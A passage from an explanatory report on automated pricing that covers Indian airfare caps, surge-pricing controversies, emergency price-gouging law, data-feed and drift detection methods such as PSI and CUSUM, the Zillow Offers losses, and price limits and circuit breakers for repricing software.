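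Stranded passengers turned to other airlines, whose fares jumped. Moneylife's *Govt Orders IndiGo To Clear Refunds by Sunday, Imposes Emergency Fare Caps* (2025) cites fares of 60,000 rupees (about $665) from Delhi to Mumbai and 69,000 from Chennai to Delhi, with some above 100,000.

Fares can rise like this without anyone at the airline deciding to raise them. The Tribune's *Why no check on airfares has SC concerned* explains that when a cheaper fare class sells out, the software moves to a more expensive one. The extra bookings were real, so the software was working as intended. Air India (2025) indicated this when it announced that it and its subsidiary Air India Express had capped economy fares on non-stop domestic flights since 4 December to prevent "the usual demand–supply dynamics" that its automated systems apply.

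That cap did not cover every itinerary. Travellers posted screenshots of very expensive trips with one or two stops, or with economy on one leg and business class on another. According to NDTV's *Air India Caps Economy Fares On Non-Stop Domestic Flights Since December 4*, Air India replied that it was "not technically possible" to cap every such combination on other companies' booking sites. Some of the most shocking fares may have been for such itineraries, and a displayed fare is not necessarily one that anybody paid.

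Better figures are hard to get. India's competition authority opened an investigation into IndiGo in February 2026 and asked the aviation regulator for average fares by route and class for the first half of December. The regulator replied that such data was outside its remit, according to Mishra (2026), writing in Hindi for Jagran. The regulator's monthly spot checks cover 78 routes, about 27 per cent of domestic traffic.

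On 6 December the government imposed fare caps on all airlines. Arabian Business lists them as 7,500 rupees for routes up to 500 kilometres, 12,000 up to 1,000, 15,000 up to 1,500 and 18,000 beyond that. The Delhi to Mumbai cap was therefore a quarter of the fare Moneylife had cited.

These caps stayed until 23 March 2026. By then the Iran war had pushed up the price of jet fuel, and airlines complained that the caps were causing "huge" revenue losses, as Khaleej Times' *India withdraws temporary domestic airfare caps from March 23* (2026) reports. The airlines did not disclose the losses, so their size is uncertain. Still, the problem is easy to see. A cap in rupees that is generous in December can fall below cost by March if fuel prices rise enough. (Fetcherr's repricing of flights during the same war also followed real cancellations and oil prices, which again suggests normal operation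 and not a faulty feed.)

### The dispute over scarcity prices

If the software works and the public is still outraged, the disagreement is about whether a seller should charge as much as a shortage allows. Take the shop with 30 units, a unit cost of 8 and demand of 200 − 10p. Suppose that when demand exceeds 30 units, they go at random to people willing to pay the price. A buyer's gain is the most they would have paid minus what they paid.

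| Price | Customers turned away | Buyers' total gain | Shop's profit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 30 | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| 15.40 | 16 | 69 | 222 | 291 |
| 17 | 0 | 45 | 270 | 315 |

Economists who defend scarcity prices point to the last column. At 17 the units go to the customers who value them most in money terms, and the sum is 45 higher than at 14. Nobody wastes time queueing or finds the shelf empty. But buyers' combined gain halves at the higher price, while the shop's profit rises by half. People who accept these figures could still disagree about which price was right.

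Critics also reject the way the table measures value. Its sum ranks a sale to a rich customer who pays 19 for a small convenience above one to a poor customer who badly needs the product but can't pay more than 15. Saxena (2025), in *'Unpredictable Airfare'*, describes a petition to India's Supreme Court in which the activist S. Laxminarayanan makes this argument, saying that wealthier travellers can plan and book early while poorer people have to buy at the peak. Policy Circle's *Airfare surge pricing tests India’s competition framework* adds that regulators should consider compulsion and a lack of alternatives when they judge a fare. The argument is strongest for someone trying to leave an area under attack.

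A later application in the same case disputes the airlines' explanation of their fares. ETV Bharat's *Don't Travel by Air* (2026) reports its example of two flights from Bengaluru to Delhi on 6 November 2026, during the Diwali season. A seat on the 5 a.m. flight cost about 15,901 rupees and one on the 3.45 p.m. flight 40,506. Both flights burn the same fuel, so fuel can't explain the gap. This is a good reply to an airline that blames its costs, but it doesn't answer the scarcity argument, since more people may have wanted the afternoon flight. The judges remarked "Don't travel by air" and declined to hear the application urgently.

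The other argument for scarcity prices is that they attract supply. Uber made this argument in Sydney, where a spokesperson told CNNMoney (2014) that surge pricing stayed on only to bring more drivers to the area. The claim is plausible for an ordinary busy night, and researchers could study it when surge pricing briefly failed in New York one New Year's Eve. An armed siege is different because roads are closed, some drivers will not go near the place at any price, and riders may need to leave before extra cars can reach them. Uber repeated the claim in its apology but gave no figures for how many drivers came.

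The supply argument is weaker for airlines in the first hours, because raising the fare doesn't add seats to a full plane. Over several days, an airline can add flights. In December 2025, Air India said it was adding flights and upgrading some economy passengers into empty seats in higher cabins while its economy fares were capped. The airline was describing its own conduct under government pressure, so this is weak evidence that caps don't harm supply, but it does show that factors other than a high fare can lead an airline to add capacity.

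A seller can also pay drivers more than it charges riders. Once Uber made rides out of central Sydney free, it paid drivers for those trips itself. In principle, it could have paid drivers four times the normal rate while charging riders the normal fare. Covering the difference keeps the incentive to drive and spares people in danger a high fare, but the high fare then no longer rations rides. When rides are free, cars go to whoever asks first or stands nearest, and some of those people could have walked.

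### Lasting damage to trust

Most people side with the critics when asked about a simple case. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked roughly 100 people about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, and 82 per cent called this unfair. But the survey recorded opinions about an imaginary shop, and people who disapprove of a price may still pay it.

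*Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism* (Anderson and Simester, 2010) reports a randomised field experiment that lasted 28 months and covered more than 50,000 customers of a retailer. Customers who had bought a product and later saw the retailer selling it for less bought less from the retailer afterwards. The effect was strongest among those who had bought most recently and at the highest prices. Surge customers are in a similar position when the price drops soon after they pay. However, the experiment involved ordinary retail, where no one was in danger, so it supports a general worry about large price swings more than any estimate of how much the Sydney surge harmed Uber.

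Most of the evidence from the emergencies themselves is anger on social media. John (2017), in *Uber Criticized for Surge Pricing During London Attack*, reports furious posts by London users, but these don't show how many people stopped riding. The crisis adviser Eric Dezenhall told International Business Times that complaints need not mean a business problem. He called the London case "more operational than public relations" and recommended turning surge pricing off faster. In India, Business Standard's *Flying through a cost storm as airfare volatility persists* (2026) reports 37,725 passenger complaints against airlines in 2026 up to September, with fares making up the smallest share. That share may understate resentment of fares, because travellers who paid a high but lawful fare have nothing specific to claim back, unlike those whose flights were cancelled.

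Switching surge pricing off can also cause a backlash. In January 2017 Uber announced that it had turned off surge pricing at New York's JFK airport during a protest stoppage by taxi drivers. Many people took this as an attempt to undercut the protest, and the #DeleteUber campaign followed. According to a headline in International Business Times, 200,000 people removed the app, which is larger than any measured reaction documented after the Sydney or London incidents.

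### How emergency price laws bind an algorithm

Many US states let sellers set prices freely in normal times but restrict prices in an emergency. To comply, a seller's software must account for when the restriction starts, which earlier price counts as the reference, and how far above it the new price may go.

Section 396 of California's Penal Code sets unusually precise limits on price increases in emergencies. Once the president, the governor or a local authority declares an emergency, a seller may not charge more than 10 per cent above the price it charged immediately before the declaration. The restriction covers food, fuel, medical supplies, transport and housing, among other things. It normally lasts 30 days for most goods and services, and officials can extend it. A violation is a crime, with up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $10,000, and the authorities can also seek civil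 penalties.

Suppose the shop charges 14 when the governor declares an emergency, and its product is covered. The highest lawful price is

14 × 1.10 = 15.40

The optimiser's price of 17 is therefore illegal, even though demand at that price exactly matches the stock. At 15.40 the shop sells its 30 units, turns away 16 customers and earns 222 a day instead of 270.

The law allows a larger increase if the seller can prove that higher costs directly caused it. The price must then be no more than 10 per cent above the seller's cost plus its customary markup. If the shop's unit cost rises from 8 to 12 and its usual markup is 6, cost plus markup is 18 and the limit is 19.80. The shop could then defend raising its price from 14 to 17, since that increase of 3 is less than the increase of 4 in its cost. Because the limit rises with costs, it avoids the problem Indian airlines complained of under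 caps fixed in rupees.

It also makes the cost feed legal evidence. Suppose the true cost is still 8 but a faulty feed shows 12. With ample stock, the software charges 16, which exceeds 15.40, and the shop can't point to a real cost increase to justify the price. This fault costs the shop 40 a day in profit in normal times, and during an emergency every sale could also be a violation.

The reference price is the easiest part to get wrong in code. If a programmer applies the 10 per cent limit to yesterday's price, the price can rise from 14 to 15.40, then 16.94, then 18.63, and each day's change will pass the check. The software must store the price from just before the declaration and compare every new price with it. A seller that reprices every few minutes needs an exact log to find that earlier price. If the product was on sale at the time, California lets the seller use its usual price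 instead. For a seller with no earlier price, the limit is 50 per cent above cost.

Housing has its own reference prices. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, a landlord whose last tenant had paid $3,000 a month could generally ask no more than $3,300. For a home that had not been on the rental market in the past year, the limit was tied to the federal estimate of fair market rent for the area. A tool that based rents on nearby listings could set an illegal rent even with accurate data, if other landlords were already charging illegal rents.

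In July 2025 the Los Angeles city attorney sued Airbnb, alleging that the company had allowed unlawful price increases on rentals after the fires. Hosts can set their own prices or use Airbnb's Smart Pricing tool, so a high rent alone doesn't show whether a person or an algorithm chose it. The allegation also doesn't show whether there was a data fault or a system worked as designed, but the 10 per cent limit applies in either case.

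New York's law is less exact. It prohibits "unconscionably excessive" prices for essential goods and services during an abnormal disruption of the market, and courts look for a gross disparity with earlier prices. Software can't apply that standard directly. In July 2014, five months before the Sydney siege, Uber and the state's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, agreed on a formula for the company to use instead. Uber would take its prices from the previous 60 days, set aside the three highest charged on different days, and treat the next highest as the limit. It extended the policy to the rest of the United States, which NDTV (2014) describes as a concession to regulators.

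If the highest multipliers on the four busiest days were 3.5, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.2, the limit in an emergency would be 2.2. Excluding the top days stops one extraordinary night from raising the limit. With these numbers, the formula would have ruled out Sydney's fourfold fares but allowed the 2.1 multiplier a rider reported in London. So a price within a negotiated legal limit can still cause outrage, which may be why Uber has gone further and made rides free. After a bombing in New York in September 2016, the company also appeared to be refunding surge fares, according to Fortune (2016).

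More recent US state pricing laws mostly address other concerns, chiefly the use of personal data to set prices and competitors' use of shared algorithms.

A law that depends on a formal declaration also does not cover the first hours of an emergency. In London the attack was over within minutes, and riders needed protection before 11 p.m. In India the government capped fares on the fifth day of the disruption, two days after Air India had begun capping its own. A seller that waits for a declaration will comply with the law but may still raise prices during an emergency, as Uber did in Sydney.

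India has since chosen government discretion over a formula. Under Rule 192 of its new aviation rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027, the government can issue directions on fares in an "extraordinary situation". The directions must be proportionate and last for a specified period. But the rule doesn't define an extraordinary situation or set a ceiling on fares, as Financial Express' *New airfare rules kick in January 1* (2026) points out. The government also dropped a requirement in a 2025 draft that airlines file their pricing methods and justify changes to them. According to NDTV's *Centre Notifies New Rules, Can Intervene In Airline Ticket Prices*, the old rules let the regulator act against excessive or predatory fares, but the new rule doesn't mention either.

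Airlines therefore can't program the next Indian cap in advance, and can only make sure that their systems will accept one at short notice and apply it to connecting and mixed-cabin tickets. The government may also have to enforce its directions more firmly, because airlines were ignoring its pricing memorandums, according to what it told the Supreme Court. Financial Express' *SC asks Centre to submit finalised airfares rules by November 16* reports that statement. On 2 December 2026 a trade body was already asking for new caps, in a letter described in ETV Bharat's *Airfares Almost Double In India* (2026). The trade body's survey put a one-way ticket from Delhi to Mumbai at 15,000 rupees, the same as the limit that the government had lifted in March.

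## Detecting bad data and changed markets

Uber's staff learned of the London attack from the BBC rather than from their own data. Most failures of pricing software never make the news, so a seller has to look for them. The seller can check its data feeds, the overall pattern of the inputs, the gap between forecast and actual sales, and the prices it has published. Feed checks are the fastest because they can run before the software sets a price. Forecast errors take longer to appear because customers first have to buy or decide not to.

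### Checks on the feed

The simplest checks need hardly any statistics. Every value should carry both the time it was measured and the time it arrived. A cost feed may deliver a new file every hour that repeats an old number, and only the measurement time reveals the problem. A completeness check counts missing values, and a range check flags a unit cost of 0 or 800 when the usual figure is 8. Another useful check compares two sources that should agree. If a shop opened with 60 units, received no delivery and sold 45, its stock feed should show 15.

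Partial data losses are harder to spot than the loss of a whole feed. Uber's *D3* (2023) describes a case in which one component of the fare was missing from 10 per cent of sessions across key US cities, because an experiment in the app had started logging fares differently. Uber trains its fare models on the affected dataset. A data scientist found the gap by hand after 45 days. Uber also reviewed its data incidents from 2022 and found that partial losses took on average five times as long to detect as failures of the data pipeline or the infrastructure.

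Uber then built D3 (Dataset Drift Detector). Every day it calculates statistics for the important columns of a dataset, such as the share of missing values, the average and several percentiles. It checks whether each statistic falls within a range predicted from the column's history, starting with the previous 90 days. The prediction accounts for trends and seasonal patterns, so a busy Saturday doesn't necessarily trigger an alert.

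D3 repeats the calculation for each city and for each combination of app version and operating system. Suppose 1 per cent of a field's values are normally missing, and a faulty release, used in 2 per cent of sessions, wipes out the field. The missing share rises to only about 3 per cent overall, but to 100 per cent for the new release. However, smaller groups give noisier statistics and more false alarms.

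Uber reports that the average time to detection fell to two days. It gives weaker evidence on accuracy, mentioning "more than 6" production issues on its marketplace and fares datasets and an accuracy of 95.23 per cent, without defining the measure. In a simulation by Uber, corrupting the fare component in 30 per cent of sessions reduced incremental gross bookings by 0.23 per cent. That is a lot of money for Uber, but a manager watching total sales would be unlikely to notice the loss.

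### Shifts in the inputs

A feed can pass all these checks while its values drift away from those the model learned from. Uber uses another tool, Hue, to compare live inputs with the training data. A common statistic for such comparisons is the population stability index (PSI), which comes up often in credit scoring. The seller sorts the values into groups and compares each group's expected share e with its actual share a:

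PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

Suppose 5 per cent of a seller's products are normally out of stock, and today 30 per cent are. The two groups are "out of stock" and "in stock", so

PSI = (0.30 − 0.05) ln(0.30/0.05) + (0.70 − 0.95) ln(0.70/0.95) ≈ 0.45 + 0.08 ≈ 0.52

The index is zero when nothing has changed. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives 0.2 as a rule-of-thumb threshold for a significant change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives 0.25 as the usual threshold for a substantial change. The value of 0.52 exceeds both thresholds, so it warrants an alarm.

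These thresholds don't account for sample size, so they can be badly misleading. In a shop with 20 products, going from one stockout to four gives an index of 0.23, though the change may be due to chance. For a seller with 100,000 products, a rise from 5 to 8 per cent means that 3,000 more products have run out, yet the index is only 0.015. The index is also the same for a rise and the matching fall, so a drop in stockouts from 30 to 5 per cent would again give 0.52.

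*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of small samples by simulating 30 days of monitoring on census data in which nothing had changed. It used ten groups per variable and an alarm threshold of 0.2. With 50 records a day, the index raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 100 records it did so on 29 days, with 200 on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 on none. Chance explains much of this, because even when nothing has changed, the index averages roughly the number of groups minus one, divided by the sample size. For ten groups and 50 records that is 0.18, close to the threshold, and the dataset has 14 variables that could cross it.

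Singh also tried the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It gave false alarms on an average of at most 0.4 days in 30 at any sample size, and it detected up to 90 per cent of the days with drift when the shift was large. Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, gave similarly few false alarms but detected almost no drift.

Singh's detailed tables show identical false-alarm counts with and without the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test when there are many. This contradicts the paper's claim that the correction substantially reduced false alarms. The result for the stability index is easier to trust because it fits the known effect of sample size.

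### When input drift matters

Even a real change in the inputs doesn't always make prices worse. Suppose the shop's unit cost rises from 8 to 12 and the feed reports it at once. Every new cost reading is now far from the old ones, so any drift statistic will raise an alarm. But the demand line hasn't changed, and the software correctly raises the price from 14 to 16.

The opposite case, in which demand changes but the monitored inputs do not, is more dangerous. Suppose hoarding adds 30 customers a day at every price, while costs and rivals' prices stay the same and stock is plentiful. The best price is now 15.50, but the software still charges 14, and a monitor on the cost and competitor feeds does not detect the change.

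Researchers call a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes *real drift*, and a change in the inputs alone *virtual drift*. Virtual drift can still do harm if the inputs move outside the range of the model's data, as when the shop had to set a price well above any it had charged before. After an alarm about the inputs, someone should therefore check whether the model's data includes such values, and should not assume that retraining will help.

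*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) tests retraining and change detectors on artificial data with a known change halfway through. When only the inputs had changed, retraining on 2,000 labelled examples raised the model's accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. In a test where the underlying rule had changed, retraining raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862. A detector that monitored only inputs missed every rule change. Detectors that monitored the model's errors also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed, and could not distinguish the two cases.

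Oda proposes a monitor that measures both kinds of drift. In 40 runs it raised no false alarms and missed no drift, though with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9 per cent. The monitor's designer also ran the comparison, so the test was not independent. The monitor needed 500 to 1,650 observations to react. If each sale is an observation, a shop that sells 60 units a day would wait about 8 to 28 days.

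Detecting drift takes longer when outcomes arrive late. When Oda held back the outcomes by 1,000 observations and then by 2,000, detection of real drift slipped from 1,300 observations to 2,300 and 3,300, a delay equal to the delay in the outcomes. A seller who waits weeks for results therefore needs earlier signs of demand, such as searches, page views and the share of visitors who put a product in their basket. These signs are less reliable than sales, but a shortage may be over before the sales figures are complete.

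### Forecast errors

For a seller with daily sales, forecast errors are the most direct evidence that the demand model has stopped working. One bad day is weak evidence, so the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the errors to detect runs of moderately bad days, which may be much stronger evidence.

The seller first divides each error by the usual standard deviation of the errors:

z = (actual sales − forecast) / standard deviation

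It then updates a running total S, which starts at zero:

S = max(0, S + z − k)

With k = 0.5, an ordinary day lowers the total, S, by half a point on average, though S can't fall below zero. An alarm goes off when S exceeds 5. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* follows the common practice of setting k at half the shift the user wants to detect, so 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

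Suppose the shop forecasts 60 sales a day, the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 5, and hoarding brings in ten extra customers a day. Sales rise to 70, so z is 2 and the total grows by 1.5 a day. The total reaches 1.5, 3, 4.5 and then 6, and the alarm goes off on the fourth day. Real sales vary around 70, but the average delay is almost the same, at 4.01 observations.

That figure comes from *XCHART Statement* (SAS Institute, 1999), a software manual that tabulates the test's average waiting times. The table below combines its figures with the number of false alarms a seller would get from testing 100,000 products once a day.

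| Alarm level | Observations between false alarms | False alarms a day | Delay for a shift of 2 SD | Delay for a shift of 1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 298 | 3.34 | 8.38 |
| 5 | 931 | 107 | 4.01 | 10.38 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 39 | 4.68 | 12.37 |

At the usual level of 5, each product raises a false alarm about once in two and a half years, so 100,000 products produce 107 a day. Staff who get that many every morning will soon stop reading them. This count covers only tests for unexpectedly high sales. If the seller also tests for unexpectedly low sales, the average gap between false alarms for each product falls to 465 observations and the daily count doubles to about 215.

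Raising the level from 5 to 6 removes almost two-thirds of the false alarms and delays detection of a large shift by less than a day, which is worthwhile for most sellers. Adding up sales by category also reduces false alarms. With 500 categories instead of 100,000 products, a level of 5 gives about one false alarm every two days, but a fault in a single product may be too small to notice in its category's total.

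The daily number of alarms is also useful. If errors are independent across products, it should mostly stay between about 85 and 130, so a jump to 1,000 means something has affected many products at once. The manual's averages assume that errors follow a normal distribution and don't carry over from one day to the next. Real sales often violate these assumptions, so a seller should measure its own normal count before relying on these figures.

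CUSUM is also slower to detect a sudden collapse than the older Shewhart chart, which raises an alarm when a single value is more than three standard deviations from the average. In a comparison by JMP, a maker of statistical software, the Shewhart chart takes 6.3 observations on average to detect a shift of two standard deviations, while a two-sided CUSUM takes 4.01. For a shift of four standard deviations, the Shewhart chart takes 1.19 and CUSUM takes 2.01. A seller can run both tests. When the shop's deliveries fall to 30 units, recorded sales are six standard deviations below the forecast, so the Shewhart chart raises an alarm on the first day.

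Retraining can prevent either test from detecting the problem. When the shop refitted its demand level every night during the shortage, its forecast error shrank from 30 units on the first day to 1.9 on the fifth, even though the price had fallen to about 11.19. Testing a frozen copy of the model from before the shock as well would reveal the problem. At the fifth day's price, the frozen model would forecast 88 sales against the 30 recorded, and its error would be growing.

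### Comparisons of drift detectors

Machine-learning researchers have developed many other tests, most of which track a model's errors for signs of change. Recent comparisons suggest that none is reliable enough to use without first trying it on the system it will monitor.

In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) compared 14 drift detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, introduced one artificial change at a random point, and repeated this 50 times for each combination of dataset and type of change. One type scrambled the order of the input columns, as a careless software update to a data feed might. Another changed the outcome attached to certain inputs, which is closer to a change in customer behaviour.

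A detector called GMA caught almost every change, but only 5 to 8 per cent of its alarms were correct. SEED, among the most consistent detectors, caught about 59 per cent of changes when outcomes changed gradually, and 23 per cent of its alarms were correct. A detector that watched only inputs scored 0.98 out of 1 on suddenly scrambled columns and zero on changed outcomes. This agrees with Oda's result and suggests that input monitors are much better at finding broken data feeds than changes in customer behaviour.

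Error rates in a shop may be higher than these. Shuffling the data removed seasons and trends, which often cause false alarms in sales data, and the tests gave the detectors each outcome immediately.

A detector's results depend heavily on the model whose errors it monitors. In tests by Cerqueira and colleagues on an electricity dataset, the Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, scored 0.02 with one model and 0.78 with another. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) reports that, on the same data, false alarms from a detector called DDM came on average 238,456 observations apart with one model and 1,408 apart with another.

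Iovine and colleagues ran ten detectors on 16 datasets and found that none was best on every measure. ADWIN caught the most changes but was prone to false alarms, while Page–Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but reacted slowly. These results differ from those of the other studies. Cerqueira and colleagues rank Page–Hinkley near the bottom, and Oda recorded false alarms from DDM in 65 per cent of the relevant runs. Because the studies used different data, settings and scoring rules, their results don't establish which detector a seller should choose.

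None of the three measured the losses from bad prices, either. A seller would learn more by replaying its own records. It can run a detector over a quiet year and count the alarms, then insert a past shortage or an artificial fault and count the days until detection. If it has no past shortage, it should at least try several invented ones, including one that develops slowly.

### Published prices

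The seller compares the price customers see with the price the software calculated and with the product's price history. This comparison can catch faults that all the earlier checks missed, because it doesn't depend on knowing the cause.

Rodion Larin, who designed a system that handles 500,000 price updates a day, describes such a fault on HackerNoon. A marketplace began requiring sellers to remove a discount by sending a zero instead of an empty value, and the system misread the discounts of about 15 per cent of sellers. Either value can be legitimate, so an ordinary range check might well accept both. Larin says that validation detected abnormal changes and contained the losses. He also says that his checks reduced the rate of incidents from 3 to 0.1 per cent, but doesn't explain what the percentages measure, and nobody outside the project appears to have verified them.

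Whether an alarm catches a runaway price can depend on which earlier price it uses for comparison. During the runaway pricing of *The Making of a Fly*, each daily cycle raised the price by just under 27 per cent. An alarm for daily changes above 30 per cent would never have gone off, but one that compared the price with the price a week earlier would have detected a more than fivefold increase.

Sellers can also monitor prices across products. If 1 per cent of products are normally at their maximum price and one morning 20 per cent are, either a shortage has begun or an optimiser has estimated that price no longer affects demand. The flat demand line fitted to the shop's sold-out days would have produced the same pattern.

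### Telling a broken feed from a real shortage

An alarm doesn't reveal its cause. When the shop's stock feed shows 20 units instead of the usual 60, several other signals can help.

| Signal | Suggests a broken feed | Suggests a real shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Sales after the count reaches zero | They continue | They stop |
| What the affected products share | A file, data supplier or software release | A factory, shipping route or warehouse |
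| Timing | Many counts change in the same minute | Counts fall at different times as goods sell |
| Deliveries | The carrier has proof of delivery | The delivery is late or cancelled |
| Rivals | In stock at normal prices | Sold out or more expensive |

The best signals come from outside the suspect feed, because two dashboards that read the same faulty database will show the same error. Data from rivals is weaker evidence, since a strike at the shop's own supplier may leave them fully stocked. Breaking the data down, as Uber does by city and app version, also helps. A fault that appears in one version of an app across every city is almost certainly in the software.

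Changing the price too early can hide an error in the stock count. If the shop really has 60 units and raises its price to 18, it will sell exactly 20, and the false count of 20 will look correct. If it keeps the price at 14 and customers arrive evenly, sales will pass 20 about a third of the way through the day, showing that the feed is wrong.

Raising the price to 18 gains the shop 80 a day if the shortage is real and loses it 160 if the feed is broken, so on profit alone the rise is worth making only if the chance of a real shortage is above two in three. Phoning the storeroom to check costs less than wrongly raising the price or wrongly leaving it unchanged.

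### Zillow Offers

Learning outcomes late was part of a much larger failure at Zillow Offers, the home-buying business that the American property company Zillow decided to close in November 2021. Zillow bought homes, renovated them and resold them, so its model had to forecast what a home would sell for months later. Unlike a shop's repricer, which sets selling prices, the system informed the price Zillow paid. If the forecast was too high, Zillow overpaid but might not find out until it tried to sell the home.

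In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). At that rate, selling one quarter's purchases would have taken more than nine months. Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to get for them, and forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the following quarter. Inman (2021) reports that the home-buying segment lost $422 million in the third quarter and that profits elsewhere reduced the company's net loss to $328 million. Zillow also announced that it would cut 25% of its workforce.

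The write-down averages about $31,000 per home across all 9,680 homes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. On these rough figures, forecasts that were only about 8 per cent too high would account for the write-down.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed forecasting, saying house prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected. Others in the industry blamed the pandemic. Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* quotes Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing-data firm Zonda, as saying that "COVID broke our models". Wolf also said that buying a home had become more emotional than ever. The remark about models fairly describes a time when recent data was a poor guide to the next few months, but it came without measured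 forecast errors, so we can't tell from it how much of Zillow's loss a better model would have avoided.

Managers also chose how much to risk on the forecasts. Zillow's home-buying revenue grew from $186 million to $1.17 billion in a year, though the pandemic had depressed the earlier figure. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports Zillow's explanation that the business could be consistently profitable only at a large scale, which would have required too much capital and made earnings too volatile. In a letter to shareholders quoted by WRAL TechWire, the company said it had aimed to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker". However, it took a large risk on the market by buying three times as many homes as it sold.

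Zillow's forecast losses for the fourth quarter support this criticism. They were mainly on homes it had not yet bought, though it had presumably already agreed to buy many of them. By then it knew it would lose money on these homes, but detecting the error did not release it from those agreements.

Zillow first blamed a shortage of labour, which was partly true. *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (Krechevsky, 2021) reports that limited renovation and resale capacity held the segment's revenue to $1.2 billion, against an expected $1.45 billion. The shortage doesn't explain why Zillow paid too much for homes, but it probably made the overpayment more damaging, because unsold homes stayed exposed to the market for longer and delayed sales postponed the evidence that the forecasts were too high. Forecast error seems the most likely cause of the write-down, and the pace of buying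 seems the main reason it grew so large.

One early signal available to an automated buyer is the share of owners who accept its offers. If two homes are each worth $400,000 and the model values one at $380,000 and the other at $420,000, owners who know the market will accept only the second offer. The model's average error across all homes is zero, so a test of that average would find nothing wrong, yet the company overpays by $20,000 on every home it buys. The company could see a sudden rise in acceptances within days, months before it resells the homes. It is unclear how much of Zillow's loss arose in this way.

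## Price limits and automatic stops

Even a good detector takes hours or days to raise an alarm, and the software keeps publishing prices until then. Price limits reduce the damage by restricting how high or low a price can go or how fast it can change. A circuit breaker stops automatic price changes altogether when a measurement crosses a set threshold. Governments and exchanges have imposed similar controls on whole markets, sometimes with unwanted results.

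### Floors and ceilings

The best price ceiling depends partly on how likely an unusually high price is to be right. Suppose the shop again has only 30 units a day and is choosing between a ceiling of 16 and one of 19. If its model is right, the software would charge 17 under the higher ceiling, so the lower ceiling costs the shop 30 a day (240 instead of 270). If the model has fitted a flat demand line to sold-out days, the software charges the maximum allowed. The shop then earns 240 a day at 16 but only 110 at 19, so the lower ceiling saves 130. On these numbers, the lower ceiling is worth having if the chance of the fault is above 30/160, or about 19 per cent. The calculation leaves out the information about demand that the shop loses by selling out every day at 16.

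Floors protect against the opposite error. If the cost feed drops to zero, the software picks a price of 10, and the shop's daily profit falls from 360 to 200. A floor of 12 would keep the profit at 320. A rule against selling below cost wouldn't help if it used the same feed, because 10 is above the recorded cost of zero. The floor has to be based on a figure that the faulty feed can't change, such as the cost on last month's invoices.

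Fixed limits also go out of date. If the unit cost really rises to 18, the shop's best price is 19. With a ceiling of 16, it loses 2 on each of 40 units and would do better to stop selling. Someone therefore has to be responsible for each limit and revise it when costs change.

The seller must also decide what happens when the software calculates a price outside the limits. Charging the ceiling price of 16 is sensible if the software calculates 17. A calculated price of 170 means something has broken, and there is then no more reason to charge 16 than any other price. The seller should treat a large excess as a fault and keep the last trusted price while someone investigates. In both cases, the log should record the calculated price next to the published one, so that the limit doesn't hide a fault from the people who could fix it.

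### Limits on speed

A limit on each price change sounds safe but allows very large changes over time, because the steps compound. At 5 per cent an hour, the price after a day can be

1.05^24 ≈ 3.2

times higher, so the shop's price could climb from 14 to about 45 without breaking the rule. If the programmer applies the 5 per cent to each update and the software updates every 15 minutes, the price can rise 108-fold in a day. Cuts compound too. At 5 per cent an hour, the price falls from 14 to below the unit cost of 8 in 11 hours.

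A longer window slows the drift but doesn't stop it. A limit of 15 per cent a week still lets a price grow more than 1,400-fold in a year. The seller also needs to limit how far the price can move from a reference price that the software can't change by itself. California's emergency law uses the price before the declaration as its reference. With a reference of 14 and a limit of 20 per cent, the shop's price stays between 11.20 and 16.80 however many times the software changes it.

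The speed limit is still useful because it gives the shop time to notice a fault. At 5 per cent an hour, the faulty flat-demand model needs seven hours to push the price from 14 to 19. The limit also slows a correct model, which needs four hours to reach 17 in a real shortage, so the shop loses a few hours of extra profit. The delay doesn't help if the fault starts at midnight and nobody looks until nine, because the price will already have reached 19.

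### The three states of a circuit breaker

The name comes from electrical engineering, and software engineers use it for any component that cuts off a failing process and later tests whether it has recovered. For pricing software, the states look like this:

| State | What the software does | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Calculates and publishes prices within the limits | A trigger |
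| Stopped | Calculates prices but doesn't publish them; customers see a fallback price | A passed restart test |
| Trial restart | Publishes prices for a few products, within tighter limits | A clean trial, or any trigger |

Data, calculated prices or results can trigger an automatic stop. The shop could stop its software when the stock feed is more than an hour old, when the calculated price differs from the reference price by more than 20 per cent, or when forecast errors set off an alarm. Data and price triggers act fastest because the software can check them before it publishes a price. The software should also stop when the monitoring stops reporting, since a crashed monitor can't raise an alarm.

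The more a breaker stops, the less easily it should trip. With 100,000 products, the cumulative-sum test described earlier raises about 107 false alarms a day at its usual setting. If each alarm stops one product for a day, about 0.1 per cent of the range is on fallback prices, which the seller will hardly notice. If any alarm stopped the whole system, automatic pricing would almost never run.

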